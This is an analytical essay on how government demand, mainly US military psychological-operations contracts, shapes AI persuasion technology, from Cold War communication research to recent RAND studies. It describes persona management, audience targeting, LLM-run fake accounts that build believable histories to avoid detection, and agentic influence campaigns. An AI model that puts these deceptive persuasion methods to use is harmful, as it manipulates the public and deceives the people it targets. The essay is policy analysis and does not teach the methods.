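# Government demand and the development of AI persuasion technology

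## What governments buy when they pay for influence

In July 2021, the US government gave the defence contractor Peraton a task order worth up to $979 million to plan, carry out and assess influence work for Central Command, the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East. By August 2026, the ceiling had risen to $1.078 billion and the government had committed $877.3 million, according to HigherGov's *GS00Q14OADU117-47QFCA21F0058*, a commercial copy of the federal contract record.

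An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a chosen group thinks, feels or does, openly or covertly. Armed forces ran such operations with leaflets and loudspeakers long before the internet. Militaries and intelligence agencies now also pay for software that runs fake online identities, research that predicts how an audience will react, and AI that writes and posts messages. People who follow the field disagree about whether this spending leads to dangerous tools that would otherwise have come later or not at all, or follows a far larger commercial market. Some think that, either way, competition with rivals leaves governments little choice but to spend the money.

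The US military called its foreign influence work psychological operations until 2010, then military information support operations (MISO). In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the old name back, as DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology* (2025) reported. His memorandum, the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), defines both terms as planned operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, motives and reasoning, and ultimately their behaviour. Most of the contracts and doctrine now public date from the MISO years and use that term.

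The definition does not require the information to be false or the sender to be hidden. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) calls an operation overt when the government's role is public, and covert when the government would deny its role if exposed. This distinction does not depend on whether the content is true, since propaganda can be accurate. According to Bergmanis-Korāts, Bertolin and colleagues in *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities* (2024), NATO's psychological operations rely on true information that is openly attributed to the alliance or one of its partners. By contrast, the United States ran a secret disinformation campaign in 2020 to raise doubts in the Philippines about China's COVID-19 vaccine. The Pentagon defended the campaign after Reuters revealed it, according to *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines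 After Reuters Report* (2024).

### Three technologies in one campaign

Persona management software lets one operator run several fake online identities without anyone linking them to each other or to the operator. US Central Command had a contract for it by 2011. Audience modelling, which militaries also call target audience analysis, uses data to divide a population into groups and predict how each will respond to a message. Automated influence uses software instead of a person to write, choose or post messages. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) revealed that US Special Operations Command had put such a system on a list of technology it hopes to buy within five to seven years.

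The three do different jobs in the same campaign. *Military Information Support Operations*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine, divides a campaign into seven phases: planning, target audience analysis, development of a series of messages, design of each product, approval, distribution, and assessment. Apart from planning and approval, the people running a campaign have to understand the audience, make a message, deliver it, and measure its effect.

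Suppose a military command wants young men in one province to stop joining an armed group. Its analysts first ask whether they can influence each group they might address, and whether doing so would help. Schoolteachers might be easy to persuade but have no influence over recruits, while older brothers might be harder to reach but matter a great deal. Audience modelling replaces some of the guesswork with data. Age, sex and education are the easiest ways to group people, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues warn that they predict behaviour poorly by themselves, and suggest adding values, attitudes to authority and access to different channels of information. Christopher Wylie, who had worked with the British firm SCL and its offshoot Cambridge Analytica, told Canadian legislators that target audience analysis is the starting point of military information operations, the stage at which the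 client looks for weaknesses in what the target knows and hears (openparliament.ca, 2018).

The next step is to write the messages, which doctrine organizes into series, each with a single objective and a single audience. A language model can draft a hundred variants in the time a person needs for one. The draft series then goes to the commander of the unit that made it and up a chain of staff officers for approval. This process is too slow for software that answers other people's posts within seconds, so somebody has to approve whole classes of message in advance or give up checking them one by one.

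The command may deliver the message openly, through an official account or a radio station. If it wants the older brothers to hear from someone who seems to be a neighbour, it can use persona management to create a false persona with a history and a plausible location.

Measuring the effect is the weak point. Clicks and replies are easy to count, but, as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues note, it is much harder to establish what a person did or refrained from doing because of a campaign. If recruitment falls, for example, the cause may be a good harvest. The doctrine itself lists competing messages and spontaneous events among the things that shape an audience's behaviour. Analysts feed whatever they learn back into the audience analysis, and the cycle starts again.

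An agentic system, meaning AI that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction, could in principle run that whole cycle, though the tasks would be familiar. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*, a July 2025 brief from a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, notes that influence staff already write messages, study audiences and run social media campaigns. Generative AI would let them do this work faster, better and on a larger scale.

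### One tool, several uses

Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning that it serves civilian purposes as well as military or intelligence ones. For example, a program might read public posts, group their writers by what they care about, and estimate how each group will respond to a message. A shoe company can use it to find runners who worry about their knees and advertise cushioned soles to them. An election official can use it on the same posts to look for a cluster of accounts that push one foreign story in the same words at the same hour. A military unit can use it to find the people most likely to believe a story and pass it on, and then target them with that story. The data and most of the code could be identical in all three cases.

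Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues expect the military to adopt off-the-shelf civilian tools, though with some difficulty. Secrecy slows the feedback that developers rely on, few people publicly discuss what success in a psychological operation looks like, and companies that know nothing about the military have to guess what it needs. The closest civilian comparison they give is social marketing, such as campaigns to persuade people to stop smoking.

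The title of a purchase is a poor guide to its purpose when the technology has both defensive and offensive uses. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, lists a contract of about $1.5 million with the firm Stottler Henke for "real-time forensics of online influence" in images and sound. The money is probably for detection, but software that can recognise what makes a video persuasive, or what gives away a fake, would also interest somebody making one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses of generative AI are "two sides of the same coin". That probably doesn't apply to every tool, since a filter that only spots copied text gives an attacker little, but it applies well enough to audience models.

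### What the paperwork proves

State demand is what governments ask for and pay for. It reaches suppliers by several routes, and each route produces a different kind of document. People who argue about this subject often cite one kind of document to prove something that only another kind could prove.

Governments usually pay for research first. A grant or research contract shows that an agency paid a particular team to work on a particular problem, but it does not show whether the method worked or whether anyone outside the laboratory used it.

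A published wish list, or a request for information in which an agency asks companies what they could build, shows intent but not that anyone bought anything. These documents are still valuable because officials often describe the features they want more frankly there than anywhere else. Forecasts of coming contracts call for the same caution. HigherGov's *Apollo* (2026) puts the successor to the Peraton order at between $1 billion and $2 billion, with an award in the last quarter of 2026, but a separate HigherGov forecast for the same work put the award in the first quarter.

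A contract is much better evidence, because it binds the government to pay for work that it has described. But a contract's ceiling (the most the government may spend) differs from its obligation (what the government has committed so far). The "nearly $1 billion" award that Peraton (2021) announced was a ceiling, double the size of the contract under which the company had done similar work since 2016. A large influence contract also does not necessarily mean a large purchase of AI. The official description of the Peraton order covers planning, audience research, message writing and software for analysis and data collection, but does not break down the spending. HigherGov estimates that the order supports an average of 1,038 full-time workers, so a good part of the money presumably pays salaries.

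The other transaction agreement (OTA) is an American contract form exempt from many ordinary procurement and reporting rules. Agencies favour it for prototypes, partly because it helps them work with companies that do not normally sell to the military. RAND lists lower transparency among its drawbacks, along with the difficulty of turning a prototype into a lasting programme. An OTA therefore shows that an agency paid for an attempt at something, but the public may learn little about what. DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype to enhance joint military campaigning* (2026) reported one such agreement, for Special Operations Command. That command leads on MISO for the whole US military, but "campaigning" in military usage covers far more than influence, so the description is not enough to count the deal as an influence purchase.

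Some purchases are hard to trace because units can pay for commercial software out of their operating budgets, with a short approval chain and a contract that they renew each year. RAND's *Acquiring Publicly Available Information Analytic Tools in a Proprietary Marketplace* describes Army units acquiring data feeds and tools for analysing public information in this piecemeal way, with no single programme in charge. A count of named programmes will miss these purchases, and failing to find a contract is weak evidence that none exists.

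All of this concerns the United States, whose records are unusually open. The evidence for China and Russia is thinner and of a different kind. According to *New York Times* reporting cited by The Intercept, the Chinese company GoLaxy privately claims it can reshape public opinion on Beijing's behalf. A supplier's claim like this is roughly the counterpart of a wish list, because it shows what the company wanted a customer to believe. Investigators have also exposed operations in progress, such as the cloned news sites that RAND attributes to Russia's Social Design Agency. These exposures prove that a campaign took place, which no American wish list does, but they seldom reveal who ordered the software or what it cost.

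### What it would mean to speed a capability up

State demand speeds up a capability only if the capability would have arrived later without it. A government contract is not enough to show this. If an advertising agency would have paid for the same tool in the same year, the government's money changed little except who owned the tool.

The claim also combines effects that need different evidence. One is that a tool arrives earlier than it otherwise would have, for example in 2026 instead of 2029. Showing this requires dating the state-funded and commercial versions and finding out whether the later one borrowed from the earlier. If RAND is right that AI mostly multiplies what influence staff already do, the relevant date is when an existing ability became cheap.

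State money can also make a tool more dangerous without changing when it arrives. A government might pay for fake people whose identities would survive an investigation, or for messages designed to wear down one particular critic, but few shoe companies want either. The useful comparison here is between the features governments request and those already on the market.

A government purchase can also spread a tool to more users, even if it doesn't make the tool arrive sooner or become more dangerous. This happens when the contract keeps the supplier in business, trains its staff or lowers the price for the next customer. The evidence for this effect is transfer, the movement of tools, methods and people between state and commercial work. A purchase can have any one of these effects without the others. For example, secrecy might produce a more dangerous tool while keeping it in fewer hands.

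There are three competing interpretations of the record. The first is that state demand speeds up the development of the most dangerous persuasion capabilities. Cases where a state buyer paid for a harmful feature before any commercial customer wanted it support this view, and the support is stronger if the feature later appeared elsewhere. Cases where the feature was already on sale, or where the state-funded version never worked, weaken it.

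On the second view, companies lead and governments follow, buying late and adapting what advertisers and AI firms have already built. Small, late purchases of ordinary products would support this view, while large state programmes that came before their commercial equivalents would count against it. RAND's brief found a "lack of substantial investment" in generative AI for American influence work, which fits this view but is weaker evidence than a budget total. According to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*, the researchers reviewed current purchases, interviewed 18 experts and held a workshop with 24 people from military influence organisations, some of whom had an obvious interest in larger budgets. The finding also describes mid-2025, and much may have changed since.

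The third view is that governments must buy because their rivals do. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns "likely requires AI at-scale responses". Evidence that rival campaigns change minds, and that automated replies counter them better than exposing them or removing the accounts, would strengthen this case. Evidence that the campaigns mostly fail, or that cheaper defences work as well, would weaken it. This view is about what governments ought to do, so it can be true alongside either of the others, because a purchase might be necessary and still lead to a dangerous tool being developed sooner.

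## The view that state demand speeds up the most dangerous capabilities

The first argument that governments speed up dangerous persuasion technology is that they fund research that companies will not. A soap maker will pay to test two slogans because the answer is worth money within months, but it has no reason to fund a study of how Iranians feel about Russia, or of how news spreads through a town after an aircraft drops leaflets on it. The US government paid for both studies in the 1950s.

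Governments also want features that advertisers seldom need, such as ways to hide who sent a message, win over a hostile audience or drown out a critic. Because the work is secret, outsiders who might object do not find out in time. When the contract ends, the firms and researchers still have the skills and can sell them to political campaigns, advertisers or other governments.

Hardly anyone defends every step of this argument. Christopher Simpson comes closest in *Science of Coercion* (1994). He argues that government money took persuasion research further than private money could have, that much of the work served covert campaigns, and that advertisers later benefited. But his main subject is how the money shaped an academic discipline, and he doesn't estimate how many years earlier any technique arrived. The historian Joy Rohde makes a milder claim about funding in an article summarised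 by the Ford School of Public Policy's *Ethical implications of defense funding in social science* (2023). She treats defence money as a driver of social science's growth since the First World War, and says it helped research but also drew decades of criticism. The newer evidence that governments want unusual features is what militaries now ask AI suppliers to build.

Scholars have also criticised the secrecy, but their complaints give little support to the acceleration argument. According to the SSRC's *The Minerva Controversy; a Cautionary Tale*, the political scientist Gabriel Almond argued that closed borders and gatekeepers, a by-product of restrictive defence funding, were the opposite of good science. The SSRC's *Minerva and Critical Public Engagement*, an essay on the Pentagon's programme of university grants, warns that without real dialogue military planners will hear what they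 want to hear and keep funding the same modellers and technical problem-solvers. Both criticisms are reasons to expect secret research to be poor. A method that no outsider can test may be useless for years before its sponsor notices, which would slow a capability's development. Secrecy speeds up development only when outside critics would otherwise have stopped the work on moral grounds.

### Psychological warfare and the birth of a discipline

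The most detailed historical case is communication research, the academic study of how media and conversation change what people think. In the United States it became a separate discipline, with its own colleges and doctorates, between about 1950 and 1955. Many of its founders had spent the Second World War studying propaganda, troop morale and public opinion for the government. After the war, the armed forces, the CIA and government broadcasters kept hiring them for what these agencies called psychological warfare. The Army's top-secret 1948 definition of the term included sabotage, guerrilla warfare and espionage as well as propaganda.

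Simpson writes that for years government money, often unacknowledged, made up more than 75 percent of the annual budgets of the leading research centres. He names Paul Lazarsfeld's Bureau of Applied Social Research at Columbia, Hadley Cantril's institute at Princeton and the Center for International Studies at MIT. His detailed account of Columbia documents a share close to that for only one year. From 1941 to 1946, about half of the bureau's budget came from commercial work, such as readership studies for *Time* and *Life*. By 1949 it was so deep in debt to the university that Lazarsfeld warned it might close. New military and intelligence contracts rescued it, and in the fiscal year 1950–51 military and propaganda agencies provided about 75 percent of a record budget. The true share may have been higher, because some projects that looked private were subcontracts from government ones.

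Other centres depended on the state at least as heavily. Federal contracts supplied 99 percent of the revenue of the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center in 1947, although part of that paid for economic surveys for the Federal Reserve that were unrelated to propaganda. Angus Campbell, who later directed the centre, thought it would probably not have survived without federal money. For 1952, the National Science Foundation counted $12.27 million of federal social science funding for national security purposes and $280,000 for civilian ones.

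The research ranged from ordinary polling to work on torture. Lazarsfeld's bureau arranged about 2,000 interviews in Iran, Turkey, Egypt and other Middle Eastern countries for Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster. Local interviewers asked people how they felt about Russia's behaviour and what they would broadcast if they ran a radio station. The bureau then wrote a confidential report to guide American propaganda in the region.

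In Project Revere, the Air Force spent about a third of a million dollars on sociologists at the University of Washington, and its planes dropped millions of leaflets over towns in five states. The researchers surveyed residents afterwards to learn how many leaflets per person a drop needed, whether repeated drops helped people remember the message, and how it changed as neighbours passed it on. Even very simple messages became badly distorted. Simpson says leaflet-dropping had no substantial civilian use, which makes Revere one of his clearest examples of research no company would have bought, although some test leaflets carried commercial advertising. The Bureau of Social Science Research at American University did work that was far less relevant to advertisers. With money from the Air Force and a CIA front, it studied interrogation, including the relative usefulness of drugs, electric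 shocks and violence.

The people who might have questioned this work often took part in it. In 1949, a Defense Department committee whose papers were classified oversaw about $7.5 million of social science research. Rensis Likert, who ran the Michigan institute, and Kingsley Davis, the new director at Columbia, were paid advisers to its panel on morale and psychological warfare, so the government relied on the judgement of people whose centres it funded. Researchers also published government-funded work in academic journals without naming the sponsor, so readers could not take the work's purpose into account.

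### What reached advertising, and what worked

Simpson claims in his opening chapter that the persuasion studies supplied much of the scientific basis for modern advertising. He can certainly show that people moved from government propaganda work into industry. Edward Barrett, who had directed overseas operations at the Office of War Information, wrote in 1953 that former staff of this wartime propaganda agency included at least six partners in large advertising agencies and a dozen important network executives. People had also moved in the other direction, as outsiders from journalism and commerce had started many of the military's wartime propaganda projects.

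The National Opinion Research Center, a polling organisation, is also an example of shared equipment. It kept a national staff of interviewers largely thanks to secret State Department contracts, and later sold commercial clients extra questions on the same surveys. The centre probably could not have kept this service going without the contracts.

The evidence that advertisers adopted psychological warfare techniques is weaker. By his last chapter, Simpson makes a much more modest claim than the one he began with. He credits psychological warfare with only "limited contributions" to motivation research and public relations, and describes industrial motivation research as largely commercial in origin and financing.

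The techniques were often disappointing anyway. In 1951 Leo Lowenthal, Voice of America's research director, imagined a "push-button millennium" in which an officer would name the audience and the desired effect, and a researcher would solve the equation. Three years later, researchers working for the government told a conference that two lines of research it favoured had produced disappointing results. Close analysis of foreign propaganda had failed to predict shifts in rival governments' policies, and tests in Germany had not supported a leading theory about when to present one side of an argument and when to present both. In 1956 Gerald Streibel of Radio Free Europe, which the CIA backed, told the association that had held the conference that his station now got its insights from journalists and other specialists instead. Every other speaker at the session attacked him, but several prominent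 researchers soon admitted that the field had run short of ideas.

The 1954 researchers could report these failures in public, which also weakens the claim that secrecy prevented errors from being corrected. Secrecy hid sponsors and some uses of the work more successfully than it hid bad results.

### One theory for every sponsor

*The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley, 2023) follows Lazarsfeld's group from 1937 to 1952 and shows that its beliefs about persuasion hardly changed after the Cold War contracts. The group held that mass media rarely change people's minds by themselves, that face-to-face persuasion works better, and that a media campaign can succeed if its organisers back it up with personal contact.

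Lazarsfeld founded a market research bureau in Vienna in the 1920s and came to America in 1933 on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship. The foundation then paid for his research on educational radio, hoping to convince the commercial networks that educational programs had a large, neglected audience. He found that most of the listeners were already educated. He advised the educators to build an audience community by community, with local events and guided discussion.

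After Germany invaded Poland in 1939, the foundation turned its attention to propaganda, and Lazarsfeld's team offered it the same idea as a way to strengthen American morale. By 1940 the team was telling the foundation that opinion in a town passes through "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely and influence the people around them. *The People's Choice*, the team's 1944 book about voters in Ohio, made this "two-step flow" famous.

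After the war, the bureau applied the theory to better causes. The American Jewish Committee commissioned it to test an anti-racist comic book on 350 readers. The comic did not improve their attitudes, and in some cases it strengthened their prejudice. Lazarsfeld concluded that tolerance campaigns needed people working in person, with mass media in a supporting role, much as he had told the radio educators. The bureau was also taking commissions from CBS, General Mills and the laxative brand Ex-Lax. Then Voice of America became a major client, and by 1952 Lazarsfeld was recommending that researchers study opinion leaders abroad to help in the struggle with the Soviet Union.

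Pooley warns against concluding that the bureau simply worked for whoever paid. Lazarsfeld cared most about research methods and the psychology of decisions, and he used his clients' projects to study both. But Pooley suspects that a funder's influence grows when the researcher is indifferent to the topic. Soldiers, advertisers and anti-racism campaigners all wanted to know how to change attitudes in the short run. After Lazarsfeld and his colleagues left the discipline, it continued to study media in terms of short-term attitude change, even though that had never mattered much to Lazarsfeld.

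This chronology fits poorly with the acceleration argument. The bureau had its central idea about persuasion by 1940, before the United States entered the war, and corporate sponsors paid for the two large studies that followed *The People's Choice*. Simpson has a partial answer. In 1951, the Columbia researcher Stanley Bigman wrote a confidential manual that taught American information officers how to find opinion leaders abroad, four years before *Personal Influence*, the book usually credited with the theory. On Simpson's account, government work in the Middle East and the Philippines filled most of the years between the idea and the book. The state therefore seems to have got a practical field method early, but that method built on an idea that a foundation had already funded.

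However, foundation money was not always independent of state money. In 1939 and 1940, the Rockefeller Foundation was assembling propaganda experts when doing so was too politically sensitive for the Roosevelt administration. It also seems to have passed $1 million from the CIA to Cantril and a colleague in 1956. Working out what would have happened without government involvement would therefore mean guessing what the foundations would have done on their own.

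### Acceleration or dependence

In *How ideas are shaped*, a favourable review of Simpson's book, Martin (1994) regretted that the book dealt only with the United States. This gap matters because if communication research had grown just as quickly in a country with no psychological warfare budget, American military money could hardly have been decisive. Simpson could not easily have made the comparison because Soviet internal documents were unavailable when he wrote and original records from Western Europe were sparse.

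Simpson's *Science of Coercion* did not change the discipline as its admirers had hoped. In an introduction to the 2014 edition, the media scholar Robert McChesney admits that it never became a standard text for graduate students. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Universities and Empire*, a later collection that Simpson edited, its eight authors agreed that military and intelligence agencies had an especially strong effect on academics during the Cold War. Their agreement supports Simpson's claim about influence, but a sponsor can influence a field without speeding it up.

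The budgets leave little doubt that the main centres depended on the state. In the 1930s, companies mostly kept their market studies to themselves and Washington paid for almost no social science, so without the later contracts there would probably have been fewer large surveys, and some would have come years later. But state funding mostly sped up advances in measurement: national teams of interviewers, better questionnaire scales, and ways of polling people in hostile countries. There is little sign that it made anyone much better at changing minds. The leaflet and interrogation studies support the argument best, because no firm would have funded them, but Simpson does not trace a commercial product to either.

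Cantril's work is a better example of a capability that may have spread. He used CIA money to survey Americans and sort their political opinions by demographic group and position on an ideological scale. Simpson calls this a forerunner of the methods that transformed American election campaigns in the 1980s. But he does not show that the campaigns learned these methods from Cantril, and they may well have developed them independently after two decades of commercial polling.

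## The view that companies lead and governments follow

In March 2012, a Pentagon office that looks for new technology received a survey of what the US government was doing to shape opinion abroad. According to the survey, private industry was already investing in the new tools, and the government mainly had to learn to use them. Several later studies for the Pentagon contain similar complaints, and they are the main evidence for the view that companies build persuasion technology first while governments buy it late and badly.

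The first argument for this view is that companies can find out faster than governments whether their persuasion works. An online shop can show two versions of an advertisement to 100,000 people each in the morning and know by evening which one sold more shoes. A military unit trying to slow an armed group's recruitment may wait months for inconclusive data. The shop also owns its data and can repeat the test the next day. Advertising funds this work on a far larger scale than any known influence budget.

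Language models widen the gap between companies and governments, because a model that a company trains to write clear, engaging text for office workers can also write propaganda. If this view is right, cancelling every military influence contract would hardly change when persuasive software arrives.

The argument is about the present more than the past. RAND's *Taking Stock of RAND's Research About the Information Environment* describes the tools of this field as "no longer the exclusive purview of national governments", which implies that they once were.

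### The Pentagon's survey of 2012

McCants (2012) carried out the survey, *Science and Technology for Communication and Persuasion Abroad*, for the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation. The Pentagon's Rapid Reaction Technology Office had listed gaps in the government's influence technology in 2009 and wanted an update. The 2009 list included machine translation, software for finding themes in online media, a radio transmitter in space and mobile printing presses that could run on solar power.

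McCants reviewed current government programmes, read recent academic research and consulted experts inside and outside government. He doesn't say how many experts he spoke to, and he gives no spending figures.

His best-known finding is that the government had made only "limited R&D investments" in three areas: social media, virtual environments and simulation games, and persuasive technology, meaning computer systems designed to change attitudes or behaviour. He also reported in the same survey that the government had invested significantly over the previous ten years in understanding and shaping foreign opinion, so the shortage was in newer digital methods.

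Companies were ahead in several of these methods. Most research on persuasive technology was on subjects such as health and marketing, and private firms were building phone software that used goal-setting to get people to exercise. Companies and universities also had better ways to measure success on Facebook and Twitter than on other online platforms. But the experts McCants consulted agreed that measures of persuasion were "abysmal" inside and outside government. This weakens the argument from feedback, because a company may know how many people clicked without knowing whether it changed anyone's mind.

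Government thinking could also be out of date. The idea that a few influential people pass messages on to everyone else was still in circulation decades after Lazarsfeld's group made it famous in 1944. McCants cites research by Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds, who found that such people rarely cause large social changes. He warns that the government could waste millions of dollars on technology based on such theories unless someone tests them first.

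The survey's appendix lists 29 programmes. Many paid for opinion polls, focus groups or assessments of particular countries, and five were conferences, seminars or exchanges. By a rough count, only seven set out to build or try new software. In one of the seven, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, wanted software that could work out a culture's underlying beliefs from the metaphors in its everyday speech. In another, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was paying for tools to detect persuasion campaigns on social media, measure their effects and counter hostile ones. An advertiser might have wanted to measure a campaign's effects, but it is hard to think of a company that would have paid for the metaphor project. The list therefore only partly supports the view that companies lead. The government was doing little with the technology that companies were developing,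 but it funded some research that had no obvious commercial buyer.

McCants also found areas where the military was ahead. It was better than many private firms at building virtual environments and simulation games, which it used mainly for training. It had also used persuasive technology successfully to attract recruits, for which he cites a study of the computer game *America's Army*. Recruitment is the military task most like selling shoes, because the army can count how many people sign up. The military's success there suggests that the lack of a clear result to aim at usually hinders governments more than any general inability to develop such technology.

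### Many small purchases

RAND's 2024 study for Army Cyber Command examined tools for analysing public information such as social media posts. RAND listed what the command needed and looked for gaps in what companies and government agencies already offered. Prices and a lack of knowledge were among the obstacles to working with companies. RAND advised the Army to put one office in charge of coordinating purchases, make it easier for small companies to take part, and spend first on tools that many others depend on and on types of tool that it lacked.

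Armbruster, O'Saben and Tran (2025), in *Scaling the Use of Publicly Available Information Across the U.S. Government*, found similar problems across the federal government. They work for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for federal agencies. Different offices, sometimes within one agency, were paying separately for the same data. The sellers had often developed their products for other customers. Companies collect card transactions, phone locations, app use and product reviews, package them to guide investment decisions, and also sell them to the government.

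Of the 84 data vendors that MITRE profiled, 40 received 879 federal contracts between the 2021 and 2024 fiscal years. The contracts were worth about $320 million in total, or roughly $360,000 each on average. Less than a fifth of the money went through shared contracts that let agencies place repeat orders on agreed terms, compared with 30 to 40 percent of federal contract spending generally.

These figures illustrate scattered buying well, but they don't measure how much the government spends on influence. They cover data bought for every purpose, from intelligence to economic policy, and the count excludes contracts of $7.5 million or more, even those with the same vendors.

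RAND's July 2025 study is the most direct evidence on AI. Besides the lack of investment, it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide plan for generative AI in influence work. RAND traces part of the problem to rules the Pentagon wrote for buying ships and aircraft. The department has since created a separate route for buying software, but it is still slow, and generative AI doesn't fit neatly into any existing route.

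Buying commercial tools out of operating budgets is quicker, but it encourages units to buy what another unit already has. Units also have trouble judging what they are buying. Purchasing staff often lack technical knowledge and don't talk enough to the people who will use the software, and the department has no standard way to assess generative AI tools. RAND proposes that the department buy widely useful products such as ChatGPT once for everyone and leave specialised tools to the units that need them.

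Influence units are also short of people. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Africa Command Military Information Support Operations* (2025) summarises three earlier reports. Two concern Special Operations Command's centre for online influence work, where a staff shortage prevented the centre from becoming fully operational and vacancies reduced what it could do. The third, from 2024, found that the Army had failed to recruit, train or keep enough influence specialists. Training for senior leaders was also late. GAO, Congress's audit office, had recommended department-wide guidance on this training in 2023, and in July 2025 the Pentagon planned to finish the guidance by June 2026.

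The word "badly" needs some qualification, however. In an evaluation of Africa Command, the inspector general examined three sets of messages from 2024 and concluded that the command had planned, delivered and measured them as Pentagon policy required. So at least one headquarters followed the procedures, though this doesn't show that the messages persuaded anyone. The Pentagon blacked out much of the finding before releasing the evaluation in February 2026.

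### Customers who wanted more spending

The organisations that paid for the CNA and RAND studies had an interest in the findings, because a customer that develops technology benefits when researchers find that the government has neglected it. The Rapid Reaction Technology Office commissioned the CNA study, in which McCants recommended ten areas for investment. According to The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025), the client for RAND's AI study was the Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate, a Pentagon body that develops new capabilities for irregular warfare. RAND told the armed services to make buying generative AI a priority.

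The studies are also less independent of one another than they look. William Marcellino is the first author of both RAND studies, and he told The Intercept that countering rival campaigns probably requires AI at scale. MITRE's account of duplicate buying relies partly on the first RAND study, although its contract figures come from Treasury data.

The findings may still be true. The inspector general and GAO have less to gain from a larger technology budget, and their reports of missing staff and late training are consistent with them. But those reports are better evidence of disorganisation than of low spending, because a disorganised department can still spend a great deal, for example on duplicate purchases.

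### Programmes the surveys missed

Unclassified surveys can cover only what officials are free to discuss. McCants's 2012 list includes polling, focus groups and a translation service for Central Command, but not the persona management software that the same command had under contract by 2011. He may have left the software out because he considered it an operational purchase rather than research, although he included conferences and routine polls. His list therefore lacks one of the clearest examples of a government paying for a feature that few advertisers would want.

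The inspector general's two reports on the online influence centre are both classified, so although the public knows that the centre lacked staff, it knows little about the centre's software. A finding of "limited investment" in an open survey covers only investment that the researchers could find and publish. This gap matters because the features that set a military buyer apart from an advertiser, such as hidden sponsorship, are also the ones the buyer is most likely to keep secret. Still, a secret programme isn't necessarily advanced, and a classified unit can buy an ordinary commercial tool as late as anyone else.

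There is even less evidence about government buying in other countries. RAND's 2025 study describes a Chinese group, known as Spamouflage, that ran nearly 5,000 fake accounts posing as American voters and used them to spread political messages copied from another social media site. A commercial spammer could easily do the same, which fits the view that states adapt ordinary tools. But the accounts are evidence only of what the group used in one campaign, not of what China had bought or was developing.

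### A faster buyer

The argument from slow procurement has also weakened since RAND finished its interviews. In 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* described a department with impressive trial projects that it could not expand. That July, the Pentagon turned to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for help with national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini in the department's shared AI portal on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By October 2026, Special Operations Command was fast-tracking the most advanced AI for its own use, DefenseScoop reported, though the deal was for planning military campaigns in general.

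ChatGPT reached the portal almost four years after OpenAI released it to the public, so the Pentagon was still late. The purchases are also for general use, and they don't show how much the military's influence units use the models. But RAND's description of mid-2025, with each unit finding its own tools, may be out of date.

The Pentagon's faster buying is consistent with the claim that companies lead, because the Pentagon is buying those companies' products. In *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026), Colonel David Bergmann gave the Army's position that "the private sector drives rapid innovation" in AI and cyber operations. He was talking about a cybersecurity project, but influence units draw on the same general models.

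### What a late buyer can still change

A government that buys late can still change what its suppliers build next. *Better Options for Data Analytics*, from Johns Hopkins APL, gives a modest example. The university laboratory built a data analysis tool for Special Operations Command. Most vendors prefer to sell data and software as a single package, and the laboratory says the government has to force them to separate the two. The command can then combine programs from several companies for one mission.

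Better organised buying would strengthen this effect. Armbruster and colleagues recommend larger shared contracts partly because such contracts let companies predict what the government will want over several years and invest accordingly. RAND complains that developers have few incentives to improve existing tools for influence work. If the Pentagon followed this advice, companies would have more reason to build what military users ask for, even if the underlying models came from the commercial market.

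Some of those requests are close to what an advertiser would want. RAND's full report, as quoted by The Sociable, discusses a chatbot that would stand in for a target audience so that a unit could test its messages before sending them. Other requests are further from the commercial market, such as cloning an enemy commander's voice to persuade troops to surrender, or, in the Special Operations Command document that The Intercept obtained, using AI to "suppress dissenting arguments". These requests do not prove that any supplier has built the features, but they show how a government could make a commercial technology more dangerous even if it adopted the technology after companies did.

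The Army has adapted technology in this way at least once. RAND describes Ghost Machine, an in-house Army tool that uses cheap, widely available technology to imitate, target and influence enemy soldiers.

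## The view that governments must buy because their rivals do

A government could accept that it buys late, and that its purchases make some tools more dangerous, and still believe it has to buy. William Marcellino of RAND thinks rival campaigns probably have to be answered with AI at scale. He told The Intercept that groups tied to the Chinese state have designed such systems specifically for "public opinion warfare".

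The reasoning goes back to *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2023), which argued that generative AI improves the messenger more than the message. Propagandists used to have to either pay many people to write convincing posts or use crude software whose posts anyone could spot. A language model removes most of that trade-off. It can give a fake account a regional dialect, a spouse and a dog, and have it chat about sport for months before it mentions politics. Once the system is built, adding accounts costs little. Marcellino and colleagues worried most about astroturfing, the use of fake accounts to make an opinion look widely shared, and thought that detection was falling behind.

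In *Channeling Augustus*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, Yayboke wants the United States to go on the offensive with agentic systems. He focuses more on choosing whom to reach and when than on writing messages. Some agents would find the important websites and accounts in a target country, and human staff would check the list. Other agents would collect new posts from those sources, flag anything unusual and suggest when and where to release a message, which they could also write. Yayboke would forbid using these tools on Americans or to encourage harm to civilians, and he wants people in control at several points. He is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea.

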